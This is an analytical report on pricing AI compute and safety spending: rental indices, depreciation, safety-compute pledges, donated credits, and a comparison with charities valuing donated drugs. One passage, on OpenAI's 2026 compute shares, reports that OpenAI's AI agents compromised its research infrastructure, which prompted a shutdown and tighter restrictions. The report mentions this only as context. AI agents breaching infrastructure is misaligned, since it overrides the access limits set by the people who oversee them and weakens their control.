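| March 2026 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 |

The midpoint of the one-year range rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, from $1.70 to $2.35 per H100-hour. At market price, a safety team that used a million H100-hours in each of those months would have reported $1.70 million for October and $2.35 million for March.

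H100 rents rose, although many people had expected them to keep falling as newer chips arrived. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to demand for AI agents, image and video generation and open-weight models. The cost of memory also rose sharply, which made new servers more expensive and led some operators to delay or abandon their plans.

Rents for newer chips rose even faster. Ornn, a platform for trading compute, priced an hour on a B200 at $2.31 in early March 2026 and $4.95 six weeks later, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). By 7 September the price had almost tripled, to $6.75, according to 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 for late November, although that figure may come from a different index.

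List prices have moved in both directions. AWS's *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances* (2025) announced cuts of up to 45% in on-demand prices for its H100 machines in June 2025. AWS later raised the price of short reservations, and ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reports a 15% increase for some H200 machines. An example on AWS's price page works out at $3.93 per H100-hour in March 2025, and the October 2026 price of $5.97 was 52% higher.

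A negotiated discount doesn't necessarily protect a developer from such increases. Large customers usually negotiate a percentage off the list price, so a 15% rise in the list price also raises their bills by 15% (InfoQ, 2026). The contract price can therefore change even if the discount stays at 50% for three years.

### What the indices leave out

Even a good price index covers few deals like Anthropic's or OpenAI's. According to SemiAnalysis, most rental business is done under private contracts of six months or longer, and AI labs dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts. One such deal can cover 24,000 to 48,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The lab often influences the cluster's design and runs its own software on it, so it buys less service from the provider than a typical cloud customer does.

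Sometimes a large cloud company rents a cluster from a neocloud and resells the compute to an AI lab. The large cloud's credit rating makes it easier for the neocloud to borrow, and the large cloud takes part of the revenue in return. The same machine-hour then has two contract prices, and neither appears in a public index.

Posted prices can also miss changes in the contract market. SemiAnalysis explains that providers usually keep their on-demand price fixed until their machines are nearly full or too many are idle. Its composite H100 index, which combines posted prices with survey data, fell only from $2.84 to $2.80 between October 2025 and March 2026, while one-year contracts became 38% more expensive.

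A quoted rate may not reflect all the terms of a rental. SemiAnalysis reported that by mid-2026, few neoclouds still offered one-year rentals, and some asked customers to pay the whole year's rent in advance. For a developer that borrows at 9%, paying upfront instead of monthly adds roughly 4% to the cost of each hour.

Exchange-traded contracts could eventually provide a more widely accepted price. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) set 5 October as the first trading day for futures on H100 and B200 rents. Dina's *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (2026) explains that buyers of identical capacity can pay very different rates without knowing it, and that the futures would give them a public reference price. Campbell reports in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that the launch missed its date because US regulators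 had not approved it in time.

### Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium

Anthropic does much of its work on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which CME's futures and Sarı's index do not cover. Dozens of companies rent out H100s, so customers can compare quotes, but only Amazon offers Trainium. AWS lists a short reservation of its Trainium2 chip at $2.24 an hour, and no independent seller offers a price that would show whether that is high or low.

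TPUs are starting to reach sellers other than Google. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, note that customers can now buy Google's Ironwood TPU as well as rent it. But Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, list seven neoclouds that Nvidia has invested in, including CoreWeave and Lambda, and argue that this discourages them from adopting competing chips.

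The available prices for an hour on one Ironwood chip vary widely. Redress Compliance's *Negotiating Google Cloud When GPU and TPU Capacity Is the Scarce Good* gives Google's US list prices and cites SemiAnalysis' estimate of what Anthropic pays. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* estimates what the chip costs Google to run.

| Ironwood price or cost | Per chip-hour |
| --- | --- |
| Google's list price, on demand | $12.00 |
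| Google's list price, one-year commitment | $8.40 |
| Google's list price, three-year commitment | $5.40 |
| Estimated price to Anthropic | $1.60 |
| Estimated cost to Google | $1.03 |

The $1.60 is consistent with the reported size of the deal. Patel and colleagues estimate that Anthropic will rent 600,000 Ironwood chips from Google for $42 billion. That comes to $1.60 per chip per hour if the chips run around the clock for five years, or $2.00 if the contract lasts only four. Both the dollar total and the term are outsiders' guesses, so the two numbers may agree only because the same analysts used the same assumptions.

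One could instead value an Ironwood hour by the Nvidia time it replaces. Ibarra and colleagues ran the same open-weight language model on Ironwood and on Nvidia's B200. When each user received 20 tokens (pieces of text) a second, Ironwood produced about 5% more text than a B200. At 100 tokens a second, their cost figures imply that it produced about 14% less. With B200s at $7.99 an hour, an Ironwood hour would be worth $8.40 at the slower speed and about $6.85 at the faster one. Training a model, or serving it at lower numerical precision, would give other ratios.

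All of these values are several times the $1.60 that Anthropic reportedly pays, but much of the gap may exist because Anthropic signed a long contract before prices rose. Anthropic and Google announced their deal in October 2025, when H100 rents were at their lowest and a B200 cost far less than it does now. Anthropic also committed to a huge volume. To separate these factors from the effect of Google's investment, an outsider would need the price of a similar five-year contract with an unrelated customer, signed in the same month.

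### What an hour costs the owner

This formula gives the owner's cost of a chip-hour:

Cost per useful hour = (purchase price ÷ hours in the useful life + hourly cost of power, building and operation) ÷ share of hours in use

Patel and colleagues value the first 400,000 Ironwood chips in Anthropic's order at about $10 billion in finished racks, or $25,000 each. Spread over five years, that price comes to 57 cents an hour. If each chip uses one kilowatt, including cooling, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the building and staff cost another 30 cents an hour, the total is 95 cents an hour. If the chip is idle 7% of the time, as Dean and Larsen assume, each useful hour costs $1.02.

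Owners largely choose the assumed life, within limits that auditors accept. Alphabet extended the life of its servers from four years to six in 2023, which reduced that year's depreciation by $3.9 billion. In January 2025 Meta raised the life of most of its servers to 5.5 years, while Amazon cut the life of some of its own from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development. The table applies these lives to the $25,000 chip.

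| Assumed life | Depreciation per hour | Cost per useful hour, 93% in use | Cost per useful hour, 60% in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | $0.95 | $1.43 | $2.22 |
| 4 years (Alphabet before 2023) | $0.71 | $1.18 | $1.82 |
| 5 years (Amazon, some servers) | $0.57 | $1.02 | $1.58 |
| 5.5 years (Meta) | $0.52 | $0.97 | $1.50 |
| 6 years (Alphabet since 2023) | $0.48 | $0.92 | $1.43 |

With the same chip and electricity bill, the hourly cost would be 11% higher under Amazon's five-year chip life than under Alphabet's six-year one, and 56% higher under a three-year life. Low use can raise the cost of each useful hour as much as a short life does. A chip that lasts six years but is idle 40% of the time costs as much per useful hour as one that lasts three years and is almost always busy.

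Investors disagree about which useful life is realistic for AI chips. 정 writes that Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against companies' shares, has accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by assuming that the chips last too long. Patel and colleagues put the economic life of a cluster at four to five years. SemiAnalysis found customers in the 2026 rental market renewing two- or three-year-old H100 contracts at the original rate, some of them through 2028, which supports longer lives. But those renewals happened during a severe shortage, and they don't show what a six-year-old chip will earn once supply catches up.

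Once the owner has fully depreciated the chip, each useful hour costs 41 cents in this example. A safety team using old machines can therefore look cheap when its compute is valued at the owner's cost, even if other companies would pay several dollars an hour to rent the same machines.

These figures leave out the cost of capital. If the owner borrowed the $25,000 at 7% and repaid it over five years, the hourly cost would rise from $1.02 to about $1.16. Ibarra and colleagues' comparisons imply a similar hourly cost of about $1.21 for an AI lab that buys Ironwood chips, and about $1.73 for a B200, which is less than a quarter of the current rent. An owner that bought early now makes a large profit on every hour it rents out, and gives up that profit when its own researchers use the chips.

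The purchase price can include support from an investor. Patel and colleagues argue that Nvidia prefers investing in AI labs to cutting its prices, because lower prices would reduce its profit margins and alarm its shareholders. They estimate that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips through such investment, without deploying any TPUs. Taking 30% off the purchase price in the example would reduce the five-year cost from $1.02 to $0.84 per useful hour. If the accounts recorded the full purchase price and treated the saving as an investment, the hourly cost would still appear as $1.02.

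### Developers that own and developers that rent

Google and Meta run most of their AI work on machines they own, while Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent. SemiAnalysis' estimates imply that an hour on an Ironwood chip costs Google $1.03 and Anthropic $1.60. If each company ran the same experiment on these chips and valued it at its own cost, Anthropic's figure would be 55% higher.

Meta's costs are not directly comparable with Google's, even though both companies own their chips. Meta buys many of its chips from Nvidia, so its depreciation includes Nvidia's profit. Google designs its own chips and buys them through Broadcom, which takes a smaller margin than Nvidia. Patel and colleagues estimate that an Ironwood chip costs Google about 44% less to own and run than a comparable Nvidia GB200 chip would.

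Google also rents some capacity. Redress Compliance reports that Alphabet's finance chief told analysts in July 2026 that the company was temporarily using other companies' infrastructure while its own supply was short. Google's average cost per hour therefore combines owner's cost and rent.

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer behind the Grok models, uses some of its computing capacity itself and rents some to Anthropic. According to the passage that Willison quotes, it is training Grok 5 at Colossus II while giving Anthropic access to capacity at both Colossus and Colossus II. SpaceX records the computing time it spends training Grok as depreciation, power and operating costs, while Anthropic records the time it uses as part of a rent of $1.25 billion a month ($15 billion a year), which also has to cover SpaceX's profit.

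The passage doesn't include the number of chips Anthropic rents, so it can't be used to calculate a price per chip-hour. The technology website devtake cites more than 222,000 Nvidia chips at the first Colossus site, but that is the total installed there and includes several models. Dividing the rent by that total would give a price that looks precise but could be wrong, because Anthropic may not rent all of those chips.

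The lower fee in May and June 2026 raises a similar problem, because SpaceX was still adding capacity and Anthropic was paying for fewer machines. The price per hour could have been lower than in July, the same or higher. The right to leave on 90 days' notice also affects the comparison with market prices, because a customer normally pays more for a contract it can end so quickly.

### The same training runs at two prices

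Researchers who estimate the cost of training AI models face the same choice between owner's cost and rent. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) applies both methods to the same set of models, each selected for being among the ten most compute-intensive of its time.

"The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" bases its main estimate on the chip-hours in the final training run, multiplied by the depreciated hourly cost of the hardware. It adds 23% for the network that connects the servers, and then the cost of energy. Google's TPUs had no purchase price, so the paper estimates what they cost to produce. Its alternative estimate multiplies the chip-hours by cloud rental prices. The paper describes this method as simpler but less representative of what developers spent, and uses it partly to check the main results.

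Training costs grew at similar rates under the two methods, about 2.4 times a year by the ownership method and 2.5 times a year by the rental method. But the methods give different amounts, for example for two well-known models. Stanford University's 2024 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, first published some of the study's estimates, including the rental figures here.

| Model | Hardware depreciation and energy | Cloud rental price | Ratio |
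| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | $40 million | $78 million | 2.0 |
| Google's Gemini Ultra | $30 million | $191 million | 6.4 |

GPT-4 cost more to train than Gemini Ultra by the ownership method, but less than half as much by the rental method. The chips probably explain most of this reversal. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on Nvidia chips, whose purchase price already includes Nvidia's profit, while Google trained Gemini Ultra on its own TPUs. Valuing TPUs at production cost leaves out nearly all of Google's profit, whereas rental prices include the profit Google would make from a cloud customer. Cottier and colleagues caution that their TPU costs are less certain than the rest, so the ratio of 6.4 between Gemini Ultra's rental and ownership estimates could be well off. But even doubling the ownership estimate would only lower the ratio to about 3.

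Both methods count only the hours of the training run. Buying all the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost an estimated $800 million, 20 times the ownership figure, because the purchase price also covers the years of other work the machines could do afterward.

Epoch AI, which did much of this work, based its later estimates on developers' total spending. It estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which roughly $5 billion was for research and development. Most of that $5 billion went to experiments and unreleased models, and a minority to the final training of released models. Epoch AI's more recent estimate of Anthropic's spending, which You describes, is also a company total. Using totals avoids the need to guess an hourly price, but they reflect any discounts the developer negotiated, so they can't be converted into hours without the contract price.

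### DeepSeek-V3's assumed rent

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, gave the cost of training its DeepSeek-V3 model as $5.576 million in December 2024. It calculated this figure in its technical report by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek trained the model on its own cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, so it never paid this rent. Many people nevertheless took the figure as the amount the company had spent.

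The assumption was reasonable for the time. SemiAnalysis' range for one-year H100 contracts in that quarter was $1.90 to $2.10 an hour, which would put the cost of the training run at $5.3–5.9 million. The cost would have been $7.9–8.8 million at on-demand rates of $2.85 to $3.15, and $11.0 million at AWS's March 2025 reservation price. If owning the machines cost DeepSeek an illustrative $1 an hour, the run would have cost $2.8 million.

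Starting from nothing would have cost far more than any of these amounts. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, including its share of the server and network, the cluster would have cost about $61 million to buy. DeepSeek also stated in its report that the figure excluded earlier research and smaller experiments, but many people left this out when they repeated the figure.

DeepSeek published the number of GPU hours and the hourly price behind its $5.576 million figure, so anyone who thought $2 was wrong could substitute another rate.

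## How developers price the safety compute and credits they announce

AI developers' statements about safety rarely include both a number of hours and a price, although DeepSeek's training figure included both. Some statements give a share of compute, which needs no price, and others give a dollar amount of credits, which the developer values at a price it sets itself. The table includes one figure that isn't about safety, OpenAI's estimate of its researchers' own AI use, because OpenAI stated the price it used.

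| Statement | Unit | Price behind it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's pledge to safety research, July 2023 | 20% of the compute "secured to date" | None needed |
| OpenAI's safety tests, July–August 2026 | A majority of one group of training runs | None needed |
| Anthropic's estimate for one week of July 2026 | About 6% of research and development compute | None needed |
| Anthropic's gifts under Project Glasswing, a software-security programme, April 2026 | Up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in cash | Not stated for the trial period |
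| OpenAI researchers' use of AI agents, October 2026 | $2,400 a day for the median researcher | List price |

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), but gave no dollar amount or number of GPU-hours.

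Pledging a share of its compute made sense for OpenAI, which was getting much of that compute through Microsoft's credits. To pledge a dollar amount, OpenAI would have had to choose a price for the hours of compute it got with credits. With a share, the same price applies to the safety team's hours and to the total, so it cancels out, unless the team gets older machines than everyone else.

The pledge's unit is clearer than the total it is a percentage of. "Secured to date" seems to fix that total at July 2023, so the pledged compute would become a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company bought more. Others described the pledge more loosely. The South China Morning Post described it as 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include later purchases. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, described the team as "armed with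 20% of OpenAI's compute".

These differences matter a great deal for a fast-growing company. A developer that has 10,000 chips when it makes such a pledge and doubles its fleet every year would run 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 chips over the four years.

| What the developer promised | Chip-years for safety | Share of all four years' compute | Share in the fourth year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
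| 20% of its compute in every year | 30,000 | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of the original chips, for four years | 8,000 | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| 20% of one year's hours on the original chips, spread over four years | 2,000 | 1.3% | 0.6% |

OpenAI's wording best fits a promise of 8,000 chip-years. The promise would be 2,000 chip-years if "compute secured" meant a fixed stock of hours, such as those OpenAI could still buy with its Microsoft credits. In that case, OpenAI would have needed a price to convert the credits into hours.

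Fortune (2024) reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had never given the Superalignment team the compute it had promised, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. Leike had just resigned, writing that the team had sometimes struggled for compute, and OpenAI had dissolved the team.

That is fairly strong evidence about what the team received, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke its promise. Less than one of the four years had passed, and the period runs until July 2027. OpenAI had also written that it expected "many teams to contribute", so compute used by other teams could count towards the 20%. But it had described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safe, so it could not fairly count compute used for those efforts. To check, an outsider would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which the announcement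 didn't include.

### Shares of compute in 2026

OpenAI made a narrower statement about safety compute in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). In July, the company discovered that its AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July it temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with more restrictions. Between then and 6 August, most of the reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) on its Astra class of models, measured by the number of GPUs allocated, were tests of safety and security improvements.

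A majority of Astra runs was only about 13% of the compute in the workloads OpenAI analysed, an estimate based on OpenAI's figures for the following week, when it restricted Astra further. Astra's GPU allocation fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of Astra's decline. The other models must therefore have had about 2.9 times Astra's allocation beforehand (0.85 × 59.2 ÷ 17.2). This means Astra had roughly a quarter of the compute, and just over half of that quarter is about 13%.

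The 13% figure is based on the assumptions that the proportions were similar in the preceding weeks and that none of the runs on other models were safety tests. It is also a share of reinforcement learning compute alone, which had just dropped sharply because of the shutdown. It's debatable whether all these runs count as safety research, because OpenAI was testing a more secure training environment that its researchers also needed before they could return to ordinary work.

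The same figures show that a safety restriction may leave few chips idle. When OpenAI restricted Astra, total allocation in the analysed workloads fell by about 2%, because researchers found other uses for the chips. OpenAI concludes that compute under new controls "remains valuable and flexible". Its chip bill would have been about the same with or without the restriction, so the cost was mostly the difference in value between the Astra experiments and whatever researchers ran instead.

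Anthropic's 6% estimate has a clearer base than either of OpenAI's compute shares because it covers all research and development compute in a stated week. However, one week may not be typical. OpenAI's figures for July and August show how much an incident can change the mix of work in a few days.

### Looking for a safety budget in Anthropic's filing

The research costs that Kahn took from Anthropic's registration statement include safety work but don't show how much was spent on it.

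Anthropic says on the cover that it is a public benefit corporation. This legal form requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. It doesn't require Anthropic to spend any particular amount on safety.

Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic is downplaying its "willingness to pay real costs for safety". This is one of ten main takeaways from the filing, none of which includes a figure for Anthropic's safety spending. A company has a reason to play down such costs to investors, but might prefer to emphasise them to regulators or researchers. The same programme, at the same price, could therefore look smaller in a prospectus than in a policy paper.

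The November amendment adds a warning about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for deciding which precautions its models require. According to Rijo, Anthropic warns that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, which could trigger extra safety rules. Following those rules would presumably use compute or cause delays. But the warning is about how fast AI is speeding up research, so it doesn't show investors how much Anthropic would spend in response.

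### Proposals for a minimum share of the budget

In 2023 a group of prominent AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They did not say how companies should price compute.

How a company prices compute affects safety's share of its research budget more than safety's share of its compute. A research budget also includes salaries, and safety teams may use more people per chip than the teams that train new models. Valuing compute at list price instead of contract price could therefore raise the total budget by a larger percentage than the safety budget, lowering the safety share even though staff and machines did the same work.

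A binding minimum would also give companies a reason to choose prices that make their safety spending look larger. A company just short of a one-third minimum could charge its safety team the list price for each hour of compute and its other researchers the contract price. It could also count the credits it gives to outside researchers at face value while recording the credits it receives from its own suppliers at zero. Requiring one price for every team would prevent the first practice, but preventing the second would take a rule about credits.

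Setting the minimum in GPU-hours would remove most of these pricing choices, but it would exclude safety work that depends mainly on people. A company could also meet such a minimum by running large, uninformative experiments, because GPU-hours, like budgets, measure the resources that go into safety research rather than its quality.

### OpenAI's $2,400 a day

OpenAI has been more explicit about how it prices its researchers' use of AI agents to write code, run experiments and find faults. In the September report, it put the median researcher's use at more than $600 a day "at API prices". Outside customers pay to use OpenAI's models through the API, so the figure values tokens at list price.

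By October the median had risen to $2,400 a day, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November report subtitled "The jagged frontier". The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) confirms that this figure, too, is based on API list prices. Over 250 working days, it would come to $600,000 for one researcher.

OpenAI doesn't pay list price for its own models. At an illustrative running cost of 40 cents per dollar of list price, the median researcher's daily use would cost OpenAI $960. An outside laboratory can still use the list-price figure to estimate what it would pay to work in the same way.

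People who repeat the number can easily leave out its pricing basis. Two days after the September report, Fortune (2026) wrote that the median researcher was "burning more than $600 a day in computing costs". OpenAI's own expense for that researcher's use of agents could be well below $600 a day, but a reader would reasonably take the quoted figure to be that expense.

Even a stated list price can make growth hard to interpret. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, uses the same API prices, and the median dollar value rose from $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, which matches the rate in the title. Over the same period, running time appears to have risen by only about 84%. The agents did 3.1 eight-hour workdays of work for each workday of human labour in mid-August and averaged 5.7 per researcher in October, though these two measures are not quite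 the same.

The gap may have arisen because the median researcher was catching up with heavier users, or because the agents were processing more tokens per hour. Researchers may also have switched to models with higher list prices, which would explain part of the growth.

List prices can change overnight. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and that of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. Work that cost $100 on Luna before the cut would have cost $20 after it. OpenAI also charges double for GPT-5.6 Sol's "Fast mode", which gives answers of the same quality up to 2.5 times as quickly. Anyone valuing internal use at list price must therefore choose both a date and a speed.

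Multiplying the median by the number of researchers would give a figure far below OpenAI's total. In the September report, the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day. If a tenth of researchers used at least $7,000 and the next four-tenths used at least the median of $600, the average was at least $940, more than 50% above the median.

OpenAI also collected some evidence of what agents are worth to their users. In a survey of 101 people, which The Rundown AI describes, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Suppose a team of ten gave up four people for those three months, and each person costs $4,000 a day (an invented figure, equal to $1 million a year). The team would be giving up $16,000 of labor a day, or about $2,700 for each of the six people left.

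This happens to be close to the list-price figure of $2,400, but it would be $1,350 if a colleague cost half as much. Answers to hypothetical questions are also weak evidence, especially when nobody will actually lose a colleague. Still, the survey measures value to the user, which list prices and running costs don't.

### Project Glasswing's $100 million

Anthropic announced its largest gift of this kind in *Project Glasswing* (2026), committing up to $100 million in usage credits for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. It offered selected organisations early access to the model so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. It also donated $4 million in cash, $2.5 million of it to two open-source security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

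At face value, credits make up $100 million of the $104 million total, or 96%. Anthropic did not state what it would charge per token against the credits during the trial. After the trial, participants would pay $25 per million tokens the model read and $125 per million it wrote. If the same prices applied to the credits, and the model read three tokens for each one it wrote, $100 million would buy about 2 trillion tokens.

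The credits probably cost Anthropic much less than their face value. Kahn's figures from the filing imply that serving customers cost the company about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. At that rate, $100 million of credits would cost it $15 million. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, had earlier used data on Anthropic's compute to estimate a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter, which implies a cost of 56 cents per dollar, or $56 million for the credits. The 15-cent figure is the better guide because it comes from filed accounts, but both are company-wide averages, and Mythos Preview may cost more or less to run than Anthropic's other models.

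The cost also depends on how much of the credit participants use, which Anthropic could not have known when it made the announcement. The table compares full use with a hypothetical case in which participants use 40%.

| | All credits used | 40% used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash donations | $4 million | $4 million |
| Credits at face value | $100 million | $40 million |
| Credits at 56 cents per dollar | $56 million | $22 million |
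| Credits at 15 cents per dollar | $15 million | $6 million |

Cash is 4% of the total if participants use all the credits and these are counted at face value, but 40% if participants use two-fifths of the credits and these are counted at 15 cents per dollar.

Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on lessons learned and vulnerabilities fixed, but not on credits used. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) announced that the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that the company was adding about 150 organisations. If the limit stayed at $100 million, the average credit available to each organisation fell from $2 million to $500,000. The initial partners can't have used more than an average of $10,000 of credits per flaw, which would have cost Anthropic at most $1,500 at 15 cents per dollar of credit. Either amount seems low for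 finding a serious flaw in widely used software, although neither includes the cost of the partners' own staff. In October Anthropic moved the members into a broader access programme for security professionals.

Some of the launch partners receiving credits could easily pay for the model themselves. They include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which are investors in Anthropic, and Broadcom, which is a supplier. If Anthropic served Amazon's free usage on machines it rents from Amazon, part of the cost of the credits would go back to Amazon as rent. The credits also work as a free trial, since participants have to pay if they want to keep using the model afterwards. These points don't make the programme less useful for security, but they make it harder to treat the $100 million as a donation.

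### Credits for outside researchers

OpenAI gives outside researchers API credits. Like Anthropic's, these buy tokens, and the number they buy depends on OpenAI's price list. $1,000 of credits could buy 1 billion input tokens for Luna before the July price cut and 5 billion afterwards. The face value of the credits did not change, but OpenAI might have had to run about five times as much computation to honour them.

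Amazon contributes AWS credits to the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Cloud credits buy machine time, so researchers can use them to train a model or study its internals, not just send it questions. Unlike credits for a company's own model, they can also be compared with market rental prices for computing.

Suppose a research group receives $1 million of AWS credits and spends them on Nvidia's B200 chips at $12.36 an hour, the price of a short AWS reservation before October 2026. The credits buy about 81,000 hours. At $7.99 an hour, the median on-demand price across cloud providers in November, the same hours would cost about $650,000. A cash grant of that size would probably have been as useful to the group as the credits, and the group could have spent the cash on something else if its plans changed. An AI lab that owned its B200s could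 supply the hours for about $140,000, using the $1.73 an hour implied by Ibarra and colleagues' comparisons, though Amazon's own cost may differ.

### Whether to count credits at face value

Supporters of counting credits at face value can point out that a credit replaces money the recipient would have spent. A university laboratory usually has no negotiated rate, so if it was going to spend $100,000 of its grant on API use, a $100,000 credit saves it $100,000, whatever the tokens cost the provider. Face value is also easier to check than the provider's cost, which is confidential.

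Face value may also be a reasonable measure of what a credit costs the giver. If Anthropic's machines are fully used, as its filing suggests, it could have sold the computing time it gives away. A credit may then cost it nearly the full face value in lost revenue, even if running the model costs only 15 cents on the dollar.

Few recipients would have bought as much API use as their credits cover. If a laboratory had only $20,000 to spend on API use, a $100,000 credit saves it $20,000. The remaining $80,000 of use is worth something to it, but probably less than $80,000. A large bank or software company might have bought the full amount but negotiated a lower price.

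The developer giving away tokens also sets their list price, so it could double the gift's face value by doubling the price, without giving away more tokens. When OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, the face value of a fixed number of donated Luna tokens fell by the same proportion in a day, although the tokens were just as useful to the recipient.

The lost-revenue argument is stronger, but it applies only when the machines are at capacity and a customer would have paid the same price for the time. Anthropic wasn't selling Mythos Preview to the general public during the trial, so the revenue it gave up was whatever its other models could have earned on the same machines, which could be above or below $100 million.

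The face value of the credits recipients use is best treated as an upper limit on what they saved, and it is a poor measure of what the giver spent. It shouldn't be added to cash as if the two were interchangeable. For example, the open-source projects that received $4 million in cash from Anthropic can pay programmers to fix flaws in their code, which they couldn't do with credits for a model that finds those flaws.

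## What donated medicine shows about valuing gifts in kind

Regulators and judges in California have spent years on a similar question, whether a charity can value donated medicine at the highest available price and then combine that value with cash. Drug companies donate medicines to US charities, often forbidding their distribution in the United States, and the charities send them to poorer countries, where the same drugs may sell for far less. A charity reports the value of the drugs as income when it receives them and as programme spending when it passes them on.

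### How a higher price improves the spending ratio

Many donors judge a charity by the share of its spending that goes to programmes rather than fundraising and administration. Suppose a charity spends $10 million in cash in a year, $6 million of it on programmes and $4 million on overhead. It also gives away drugs that would cost $90 million at US wholesale prices but $2 million on the international market.

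| How the charity counts the drugs | Programme spending | Total spending | Programme share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At US prices | $96 million | $100 million | 96% |
| At international prices | $8 million | $12 million | 67% |
| Not at all (cash only) | $6 million | $10 million | 60% |

The patients receive the same pills in all three cases. If the drugs are worth *d* million dollars, the programme share is (6 + *d*) ÷ (10 + *d*), which approaches 100% as *d* rises.

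The cash-only figure matters because a charity can't pay for postage or salaries with donated drugs. On average, $40 of every $100 donors give this charity in cash goes to overhead, whatever the drugs are worth. The high price put on the drugs and the mixing of cash with goods both mislead a donor who reads "96%". Using international prices would correct most of the error, but not all.

Actual price gaps can be even wider than in this example. *AB 1181* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2019), an analysis of a proposed California law, quotes the state's Attorney General on deworming pills that cost 2 cents each on world markets. Some charities valued them at $16.25 each, about 800 times as much.

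The gap also differs greatly between drugs. According to Nonprofit Business Advisor's *California cites charity over gifts-in-kind valuations, financial reporting* (2018), Catholic Medical Mission Board (CMMB), a New York charity, valued a 2012 shipment of simvastatin to Nicaragua at $924,671, while the Attorney General valued it at less than $5,000. CMMB valued two other drugs it sent to Haiti in 2015 at $206,660, and the Attorney General valued them at less than $75,000. A standard discount large enough to correct the Haiti valuation would still have left the simvastatin valued at more than 60 times its international price.

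Two subsidiaries of Giving Children Hope bought medicines from a European wholesaler and donated them to the parent charity, which valued them at almost $35 million in its reports. The committee's analysis puts the purchase price at under $225,000, while The NonProfit Times' *California Governor Vetoes GIK Valuation Legislation* gives $255,000. On either figure, the reported value was more than 130 times what the subsidiaries had paid. The charity settled with the state, and NASCO's *Attorney General Becerra Announces $410,000 Settlement with Giving Children Hope* reports that $10,000 of the settlement came from the charity's directors, officers and accountant.

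### The orders against three charities

In March 2018, California Attorney General Xavier Becerra ordered CMMB, Food for the Poor and MAP International to stop making fundraising claims that the state considered deceptive. The NonProfit Times' *Charities Get Cease And Desist From California AG* lists penalties of $1.088 million for Food for the Poor, $409,575 for CMMB and $158,725 for MAP International, about $1.66 million in all. The state could charge up to $1,000 for each violation.

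Becerra argued that the charities broke accounting rules by valuing these drugs at US prices, because the donors had barred the drugs from the US market. The choice of price affected most of CMMB's reported revenue, since drugs and medical supplies made up 84% to 94% of it between 2012 and 2015. The state also argued that the charities' advertised ratios misled people who gave cash.

The California Court of Appeal's *Catholic Medical Mission Board, Inc. v. Rob Bonta* (2025) gives the competing figures for two of the charities. The figures in the last column come from the administrative law judge who first heard the charities' challenges.

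| Charity | Programme share it advertised | Share of cash, according to the state | Share of cash, according to the judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food for the Poor | More than 95% | 66.2% in 2013, 67.4% in 2015 | Less than 70% |
| CMMB | 97% | 60.5% in 2014 | Less than 80% |

### The charities' defence

All three charities replied that they followed US accounting rules and that independent auditors had confirmed this every year. CMMB called the dispute a difference of opinion about how to value medicines. In a public statement, CMMB (2018) added that many similar organisations, which California had not yet reviewed, had received high ratings from the charity-rating website Charity Navigator.

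The accounting argument for US prices depends on the donor's condition binding only the charity that receives the gift. In a letter to FASB, the California Attorney General wrote that his office understood the board to take this view. Fair value is what a buyer would pay, and a buyer who isn't bound by the condition could sell the pills in the United States. That buyer would pay something close to the US price, even though the charity itself may never make that sale.

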